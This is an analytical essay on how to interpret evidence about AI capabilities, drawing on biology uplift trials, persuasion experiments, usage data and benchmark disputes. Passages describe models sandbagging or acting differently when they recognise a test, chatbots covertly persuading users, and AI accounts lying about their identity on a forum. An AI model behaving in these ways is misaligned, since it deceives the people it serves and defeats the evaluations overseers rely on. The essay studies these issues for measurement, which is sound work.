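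For some years, models did worse than experts on written biology tests, which helped companies rule out serious risks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The tests could no longer rule out much, but a high score didn't show that a beginner could do laboratory work with the model's help.

### Beginners in a laboratory

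*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run by the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose safety classifiers were switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Neither group received technical instruction, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

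The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the results are compatible with AI lowering it to below 2% or raising it to about 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

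Results on parts of the work were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis designed after the data were collected, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps are not independent, because anyone who gives up early on a task misses all of its later steps.

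Beginners got much more from AI when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high, which is still above the top of the laboratory trial's interval, 2.62. Both studies compared beginners with AI to beginners with the internet, so inexperience alone can't explain why AI helped so much less in the laboratory. On a computer-based test of long-form virology questions, though, there was no clear difference between people with AI, who scored 0.53, and people without it, who scored 0.58.

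### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

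The participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that more use would not have helped, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

A later analysis suggests that the problem lay in the advice itself. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a task that begins with a planning decision that requires no manual skill. According to the trial's records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the right ones. But many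 also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

This raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks.

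The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about current models. Four leading models came out while it was running, and replaying old questions to newer models can't show whether beginners would follow the better answers. The researcher writing for METR, who worked on the trial, proposes running new trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a major biology benchmark, so the main obstacle is finding people who can run such studies well.

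Experts had expected a larger effect. Before the results came out, biologists and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. Seeing the other forecasts could alone have caused much of this convergence. The forecasters also thought that if AI made success five times as likely in a future trial, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high. They evidently regarded laboratory skill as just one of several obstacles.

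### Persuasion in experiments and in daily life

Tests of persuasion have an advantage over tests of biological risk because researchers can measure the real outcome on a small scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI shifted people's opinions on UK policies 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

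People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the last experiment used money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the canvassers increased the average gift by 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. This is better evidence than a change of opinion, particularly because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. But giving away part of a small bonus is very different from making an ordinary donation.

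In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

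| Study | What the AI did | Effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a policy in one conversation | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Asked for a donation in one conversation | 21 pence of a £1 bonus | None detected after about 4.5 months |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly in one conversation | 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question | Not reported |
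| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly for eight weeks | 1 percentage point on the same question | Not reported |

The last two rows are especially useful to compare because they come from a single experiment with one policy and one measure of opinion. On the study's finer scale, eight weeks of covert argument had about 9% of the effect of the open conversation. The average effect is the share of people who encounter the argument multiplied by its effect on those who do. The covert result is therefore equally consistent with an argument as strong as the open one that reached only 9% of users and with one about a tenth as strong that reached everyone. The difference matters because, if few users encountered the argument, a company that wanted to influence its users could increase the effect by making its chatbot raise the topic more often.

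Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this. Their AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while elite debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage therefore depended on people reading a lot of text, and the participants were paid to take part.

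In real campaigns, few voters respond. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one Democratic firm sent over 3 million AI text messages during the 2026 midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations, about one for every 86 messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Even if each reply had led to a conversation that moved the voter by 12.9 points, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been 0.2 points.

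Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on elections. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is some evidence against a very large effect, but polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the experiments tested conversations rather than advertisements. A shift of 0.2 points would also be too small to detect in such data.

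Experiments can understate persuasion too. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI is as persuasive in the world as in experiments, but describes a case that points the other way. In OpenAI's internal test, raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of those by people on a Reddit debating forum. When researchers from Zurich covertly used the same model on the forum, its rate of changing minds was at about the 98th percentile. The two figures measure different things, so the 20-point gap is not a precise estimate of how much the test understated persuasion. But the covert accounts also lied about who they were, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor, which a manipulator would readily do but an ethical experiment would forbid.

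### How a test can understate a model

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness, the computing environment and the limits on how many tokens a model could use. Key models performed significantly better when it retested them, so the old scores had understated what they could do on this kind of task. Because all three things changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed. Models rarely reach the new token limits unless they get stuck in a loop, so even higher limits would probably add little in that set-up.

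Someone who wants to misuse a model can make the same kind of improvement. They can spend months building better tools and learning how to prompt it, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Outsiders also share what they build, so a model can become more useful after its release even if the model itself doesn't change.

Repeated attempts can make a bigger difference than better tools. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

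$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time would look harmless in a test with one attempt per task, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. To benefit, the user must be able to recognise the success and tolerate the failures. Both are usually easy in software, because a program can quickly check whether another program works. In a laboratory, each failed attempt can take days of work. Real attempts also tend to fail for the same reason, so repetition helps less than it would if they were independent.

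Refusals and safety filters also lower scores, as they did on GDPx. If a model declines half of the questions in a test and answers 60% of the others correctly, it scores 30%. That is a fair estimate of the help an ordinary user would get from the product, but 60% is a better estimate for someone who gets around the safeguards, or who has downloaded a model and trained it not to refuse. The 60% may be too high or too low if the declined questions are harder or easier than the rest. Active Site's trial had the classifiers switched off, so it was closer to the second situation. Beginners using the public versions of those models might have received even less help.

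### Models that recognise a test

The evaluation awareness mentioned in the first section can come from small clues, such as an artificial scenario, a familiar question format or files that no real company would have.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, the worry is that a model might hide what it can do, known as sandbagging. Experiments published in 2024 had already shown that models can deliberately do worse on such tests. Let a model recognise a share $r$ of its test runs, and let its success rate be $a$ when it notices nothing and $b$ when it does. Its score is then

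$$(1-r)\,a + r\,b.$$

If $a$ is 60%, $b$ is 20% and the model recognises half of the runs as tests, it scores 40%. If it recognises 90% of them, it scores 24%, although its ability is the same. If a model recognises every test but always does its best, $b$ equals $a$ and its score is accurate. Measurements of how often models recognise tests therefore give a reason to suspect a score, but they don't measure how wrong it is.

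To estimate the error, testers can give a model the same tasks with and without the clues and compare the results. A large difference would be strong evidence of a problem. If there is no difference, the model may use the same share of its ability either way, or it may have identified both versions as tests. Testers can also train the model directly on similar tasks. If its score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the ability already.

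Test awareness can also make a model look safer without affecting its measured ability. A model may show the knowledge needed to do something harmful but decline to do it when it detects signs of a test. Its capability score would then be right, but its refusal would not show that it will also decline in real use.

### What does it mean that a model failed?

"The model failed our test" is often a report of zero successes in a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model fails all of 50 independent attempts at a task. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is

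$$1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

At that rate, a user would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 50. The test shows that the model is unreliable at this task, but it doesn't rule out success by someone persistent. Running more attempts would lower the limit, but only for the same harness, prompts and budget. If the harness lacked a tool, even 50,000 failures would not show what the model could do with it.

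A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. Unless the scoring is faulty or the answer leaked, one success proves the model can do the task under some conditions. A failure could come from the model, the harness, the budget, a filter, the user or deliberate underperformance. How much a failure should change a capability claim depends on how many of the other causes the testers have ruled out.

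Notebooks from the biology trial showed that about half of the people who started the planning task had been working from a plan that could not succeed. The trial therefore did not test their hands-on skill. Its low success rate had seemed to support the view that a lack of such skill would keep beginners from doing this work, whatever a model told them. But these participants failed because of their plans, a problem that newer models have partly removed.

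The other 29 are more informative because they had suitable materials and a suitable method, and 17 of them still failed. Those failures are more direct evidence of a practical barrier than the trial's main result, because the most common planning mistakes can't explain them. But the evidence covers only beginners using models from 2025. A newer model might be better at spotting what went wrong at the bench, and a trained biologist would not face the same barrier. The researcher writing for METR thinks some of the most serious risks require trials with teams of experts, but expects these to be harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

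## What can usage data and surveys show about capability?

Randomised trials are slow, so their results often describe models that people no longer use. Usage records and surveys are quicker and cover many more kinds of work, but they give researchers much less control than a benchmark or trial, where researchers choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. In ordinary use, people choose which tasks to give the system, how carefully to check the result, and whether to tell anyone when it fails. These choices depend only partly on what the system can do.

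| What researchers observe | What affects it besides capability |
|---|---|
| Which tasks people give to AI | Who has access, and what they expect to work |
| Whether people keep the output | How carefully they check it, and how good it has to be |
| How much time people say they save | Their guess at how long the work would have taken without AI |
| How much people spend on AI | The price, who pays, and hopes of later benefits |
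| How many failures people report | The number of uses, and whether anyone notices and reports a failure |

### Access, acceptance and spending

People whose employer pays for an AI subscription are far more likely to use AI for work than people on free versions, according to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*. Low use in an occupation may therefore mean only that employers haven't bought access. But employers presumably buy subscriptions for jobs where they expect AI to help, so this pattern alone can't show whether low use is due to lack of access or to AI's limited ability.

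Acceptance rates look more like a measure of success. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), researchers asked 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common work tasks. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid only 5%. However, people also keep bad work if they don't notice what is wrong with it. If a share $p$ of outputs is good enough and users catch a share $d$ of the rest, they keep

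$$p + (1-p)(1-d).$$

If $p = 60\%$, users who catch half of the bad outputs keep 80% of all outputs, and users who catch nine in ten keep 64%. Epoch AI warns that editing is not a direct measure of quality, and it found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, although some of those workers may have done more or better work.

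Spending shows that buyers expect some benefit, but the benefit can be small. A firm that pays $100 a month for AI for a worker who costs $50 an hour breaks even if the AI saves that worker two hours a month. The amount of computing people use is no better a guide to success. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) finds that conversations about better-paid work tend to use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

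### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. It also asked three differently worded questions about how AI affected the value of their work to themselves, their team or its leaders, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

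The two can differ because, as in the earlier example of the chart, people use AI for tasks they would not have done by hand. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does everything else as before. Doing that week's tasks without AI would have taken

$$0.9 + 30 \times 0.1 = 3.9$$

weeks, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. If the website hardly matters, the value of the week's work has barely changed. METR had expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

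METR doubts the size of the reported gains, for several reasons. It recruited people through the programming site GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. Answers to the different questions were broadly consistent, but answers to two of the value questions differed noticeably when METR had intended them to match. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half the value in one month without it.

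METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. They may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

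Looking back, the median respondent estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in the trial believed at the time, although AI was slowing them down. If people still overestimated by the same proportion, a reported gain of 2 times would be a real gain of about 1.3 times. This is only a rough illustration, because the trial measured speed among 16 developers, and people may have become better or worse at estimating since.

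Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments. But METR points out that most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later and most of the experiments from 2024 or earlier, so better models could explain some of the difference.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because nobody had to pay, a language model estimated the salaries, and employers get most of the benefit from their workers' AI tools.

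### What each kind of evidence is good for

METR still considers surveys useful, because other kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

| Evidence | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Standardised, and cheap to repeat with changes | Favour tasks that are easy to score; may overstate ability in practice |
| Randomised trials | Carefully controlled, and potentially close to real work | Very expensive; can be hard to relate to the question of interest |
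| Usage data | Large, fairly cheap, and cover many kinds of tasks | Users select the tasks; hard to interpret |
| Surveys | Cheap, broad, and able to ask what other methods can't measure | People struggle to answer complex questions about quantities |

METR adds that trials may become even more expensive as AI improves, because participants will need more extra time for the tasks they must do without it.

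Agreement between two kinds of evidence is most informative when they are unlikely to share an error. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated from the records of seven staff members that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The survey's median of 3 falls within that range. But both figures can include tasks that people took on only because AI made them quick, so their agreement is little evidence of how much AI increased the value of people's work. METR treats its estimate as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

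### How Anthropic infers success from usage records

Anthropic (2026) analysed a million chat conversations with its model Claude and a million records from its API, the interface through which firms build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Claude read the transcripts and judged whether it had completed each task; Anthropic did not ask users whether the work was good. By Claude's judgement, it succeeded in 67% of chats and 49% of API records.

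Anthropic compared Claude's judgements with a researcher's on a small set of chats that users had shared as feedback, and checked the API judgements using internal and artificial data. It is confident that its measures point in the right direction but doesn't regard them as exact. The API figure is also limited because each record contains only one request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude couldn't see whether the next reply fixed a mistake.

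Success fell as tasks got longer, so Anthropic could estimate something like METR's time horizon. API success fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. For chat, success would fall to 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued in a straight line. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading Anthropic model at the time, was about 2 hours.

The 19-hour figure doesn't show that Claude did better in practice than on the benchmark. METR timed people on most of its tasks and scored the results with a program, whereas Anthropic had Claude estimate how long a person would need and judge whether the task had succeeded. Chat users could also split up a long task and correct Claude along the way. The figure therefore describes what people and Claude achieved together on tasks that people had chosen, not how long a task Claude could do alone.

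Success rates in a later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), depend heavily on how success is defined. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It counts a session as a "verified" success if Claude judges that the user got what they wanted and the transcript also contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matches the task, or the user's explicit approval. Among users who seemed to be novices, 15% of sessions were verified successes and 77% were at least partial successes. Among users with intermediate or greater expertise, 28% to 33% were verified successes and 91% to 92% were at least partial successes.

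The true success rate could be higher than the verified one, because a satisfied user may close the program without saying so. Managers had the highest verified rate of any occupation, perhaps because they are more likely to say when they have what they asked for. But a verified success may still prove useless later, and Anthropic can't see whether anyone went on to use the code.

The link between expertise and success is also less certain than it looks. Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Claude may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went well.

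### How choosing tasks changes the success rate

Suppose type $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of a worker's tasks, the worker gives a share $u_k$ of those tasks to AI, and the AI succeeds on a share $a_k$. The success rate in use is

$$\frac{\sum_k q_k u_k a_k}{\sum_k q_k u_k}.$$

If the worker gives AI the same share of every type of task, this equals the success rate on the whole job. It is higher if the worker favours tasks that AI does well.

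Suppose half of the tasks in a job are routine and half are hard, and a benchmark has the same mix. A model succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, so it scores 55%. A worker with 100 tasks knows roughly what the model can do, and gives it 45 routine tasks and 5 hard ones. The model succeeds on an average of 41.5 of these 50 tasks, or 83%. That is 28 points above its benchmark score, although the model, the job and the standard for success are the same.

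Then a better model comes out, and the worker trusts it with more of the hard tasks.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 20% | 50% |
| Benchmark score | 55% | 72.5% |
| Tasks given to AI, out of 100 | 45 routine, 5 hard | 45 routine, 35 hard |
| Success rate in use | 83% | 75% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 41.5 | 60.25 |

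The success rate in use falls by 8 points even though the new model is better at everything. Anthropic warns of this effect in its own records, where better models may not raise success rates because users may bring them harder problems. The number of tasks completed correctly reflects the improvement here, but researchers would also need to know about the tasks the worker did not give the model to calculate a success rate for the whole job.

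Users don't always favour easy tasks. Claude succeeded less often in countries where users wrote more sophisticated prompts, and Anthropic suggests that educated users may attempt harder tasks. In METR's second developer trial, developers kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the study, which lowered the measured benefit.

Use can also lag behind ability because people take time to trust a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts it. The 99.9th percentile of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no sudden jumps when new models came out. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Anthropic calls the gap between what models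 could do alone and what users let them do a "deployment overhang".

The steady growth is decent evidence that habit and trust had been holding back use, though the product was also improving. It doesn't show how large the overhang is. Anthropic contrasts the 45 minutes with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. If Claude can finish a job in 45 minutes that takes a person five hours, both figures could be right without any overhang.

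### Do slow economic effects show that benchmarks are inflated?

In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, while AI's economic effects remained muted. Later figures are also modest. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. If AI were as capable as its scores suggest, one might expect more firms to use and profit from it.

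One problem with this argument is that large savings on some tasks can add up to very little across the economy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, and 70% of those, or about 39% of all workers, had done so in the past week.

| Time that the past week's users said AI saved | Share of these users |
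|---|---|
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |
| None | 10% |
| AI took extra time | 3% |

If "more than four hours" means six on average, these users saved about two hours each. Averaged over all workers, the saving is about 0.8 hours, or 2% of a 40-hour week. Even if everyone estimated correctly, such a small saving would be hard to detect in national statistics, especially if some workers used the time for longer breaks.

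Profits are an even less direct measure of capability. If every firm in an industry saves money with the same AI system, competition may lead them to lower their prices, so their profits may not rise. The share of businesses that use AI is also a poor guide to how many people use it, because a shop with three employees can count the same as a bank with thousands.

Another possible explanation is that the scores are right but people read too much into them. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives three reasons why people still write their own emails when AI can do software tasks that take an hour. It was written when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, but the reasons don't depend on that figure. First, horizons vary greatly between fields. Second, they shrink when a task requires more reliability. A one-hour horizon at 50% success was about 15 minutes at 80%, and would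 be less than a minute at 99% if the fitted curve held that far. Third, real tasks come bundled with others. To answer an email about a job, an AI has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk.

The first two reasons concern limits on what models can do. The third is partly an obstacle to adoption, since a firm can give an AI access to calendars and past messages but must first deal with privacy and security. Fortune's *Fed study* (2026) describes AI's slow effect on productivity as part of a century-old pattern, which would favour delay as an explanation.

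Surveys of non-users don't show how much non-use is due to tools that can't do the job and how much is due to employers who haven't introduced them. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues, in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, while only 14% said they didn't understand how to use them. The most common answer doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

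Evidence about experience with AI has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that longer-term users attempt more valuable tasks and get more successful responses. This may be because people learn to use AI better over time, or because those for whom it worked badly stopped using it.

A better test is to remove the obstacles to adoption and see how well models do the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye's study of 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, described earlier, came close to this. Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee, but none met Epoch's standard on any task. Slow adoption can't explain that result. We also can't use it to explain the lack of economic effects, because most people don't use AI to replace an employee. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that workers still mostly use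 AI for only part of a task.

The economic figures are therefore good evidence against the claim that firms can already hand most office jobs to AI, but weak evidence that benchmark scores are too high. Limited use and small average savings would produce similar figures even if every score were accurate. Low gains would be stronger evidence that the scores are too high if they came from firms that had bought good tools, trained their staff and reorganised the work, and whose tasks closely resembled those in the benchmark.

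### Why incident counts don't give a failure rate

Reports of AI failures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people used the system. If people use it $N$ times, it fails at rate $f$, someone notices a share $d$ of the failures and reports a share $r$ of those, the expected number of reports is

$$N f d r.$$

The same number of failure reports can reflect very different failure rates, depending on how often people used the system. Suppose people file 100 reports, having noticed half of all failures and reported a fifth of the ones they noticed. The system then failed about 1,000 times, which is 10% of the time if people used it 10,000 times, but 0.01% if they used it 10 million times.

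Trends in failure reports can be just as misleading. If reports double in a year while use grows fourfold, the failure rate has halved, assuming people notice and report the same share of failures as before. But news coverage can prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored, while a firm that fears for its reputation may not disclose its failures. Some of the worst failures may also be the hardest to notice, such as a plausible but wrong figure in a document that nobody checks.

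Even when the number of uses is known, the meaning of a rate depends on what is being counted. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an AI agent such as running a program or sending a message, and used Claude to estimate that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible. That is a proper rate, but it measures how often agents take a type of action rather than how often they fail. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible, for example, but most such emails may be fine.

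It also says little about how often a whole job includes an irreversible action. If a job took 50 calls and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the share of jobs with at least one would be

$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 33\%.$$

If irreversible actions cluster in a few jobs, the share could be much lower. Anthropic could not link separate API calls into jobs, so its data don't show whether the actions cluster this way.

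## When should a result from a new setting change a capability claim?

How much a result from a new setting matters depends on the kind of claim. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers down, which is good evidence against the claim that those tools saved such developers time. The result hardly weakens the claim that the models could fix software bugs, because they had already fixed hundreds.

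### Five kinds of claim

A firm might use an AI system to copy amounts from invoices into its accounts. Someone could claim that the system can do this at least once, that it does so reliably in a stated setting, that it ranks above another system, that it cannot do the task, or that it will save the firm money.

| Claim | What a success elsewhere implies | What a failure elsewhere implies |
|---|---|---|
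| It can do this at least once | Proves the claim, if the success is genuine | Very little, unless testers tried hard and in several ways |
| It does this reliably in a stated setting | Little from one case; a high success rate counts if the settings are alike | Little from one case; a high failure rate counts if the settings are alike |
| It outranks another system | Nothing, until the other system has tried the same cases | Nothing, until the other system has tried the same cases |
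| It cannot do this | Refutes the claim, if the success is genuine | Some support, depending on which other causes testers have ruled out |
| It will produce a given benefit | Some support, if someone also measured what happens without the system | Depends on how cheaply people can catch and repair the failure |

A single success proves that a system can do a task at least once and refutes the claim that it cannot. Reliability claims, however, already allow for some failures. If a system handles 90% of invoices correctly, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong in a sample of ten. Five or more errors in ten would be strong evidence against the 90% claim, because a system that accurate would make that many in only about one of every 600 such samples.

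Models can keep the same ranking even when their accuracy drops sharply, as they did in the ImageNet retest. A system can also succeed at its task without a clear benefit, as in the Kenyan clinics where AI improved the notes but didn't clearly help patients recover. Even a system that often fails can be useful if people recognise its bad work at a glance.

### How far should one failure move a belief?

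Suppose a buyer is 70% confident that a system reliably processes invoices like the firm's, and then hears that it failed a trial at another company. If the claim is false, the system had an 80% chance of failing that trial. But the other company used blurred scans and gave the system no list of suppliers, so it had a 30% chance of failing even if the claim is true. The rule for updating a belief is

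$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{failure})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{false})}.$$

Here the right-hand side is $\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.3}{0.8}=0.875$, which corresponds to a belief of about 47%. If the trial had used clean scans and a complete supplier list, a reliable system might have failed it only 5% of the time. The same failure would then have cut the buyer's belief to about 13%.

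A poor setup weakens the evidence from a success much less than the evidence from a failure. Passing the poor trial would have raised the buyer's belief from 70% to 89%, compared with 92% for passing the sound trial. Bad scans explain a failure well, but they don't explain why an unreliable system would succeed.

A second failure with the same blurred scans would add little evidence, because the scans could have caused both. Initial confidence also matters. Someone who was 95% confident in the claim would still be 54% confident after the failure in the sound trial, so two reasonable people can see the same result and disagree about whether the claim is probably true. In practice, though, people mostly disagree about the likelihoods, especially about how often a capable system would have failed the test anyway.

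### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a well-known argument from failure, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models (language models that write out long intermediate steps before answering) on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves. For each puzzle size, the researchers collected 25 answers per model and checked every move with a simulator.

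Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond a certain size their accuracy dropped to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had plenty of room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. In River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together, models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general reasoning ability beyond certain levels of complexity.

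Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came mostly from the design of the tests. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution because they had six or more pairs and a boat that held only three. Every solver fails an impossible puzzle, whether or not it has the capability, so the two likelihoods in the updating rule are equal and the failure should not change anyone's belief.

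The other main criticism was that long solutions can exceed a model's output limit, and that models sometimes cut their answers short on purpose. One output included the explanation "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded.

The output limit can't explain most of the collapse. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could produce 64,000. The limit would only matter at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before that and suggests that models inaccurately estimate how much they can output. Asking for a program also tests a different ability, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are in many textbooks and a model can reproduce one without being able to carry out the moves. Lawsen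 also ran too few trials to support firm conclusions.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They added that the first mistake in an eight-disk solution typically came around move 40 of 255, long before length could be a problem. When they made DeepSeek-R1 choose its most likely output at every step instead of sampling, its accuracy still collapsed, so unlucky sampling wasn't the cause either.

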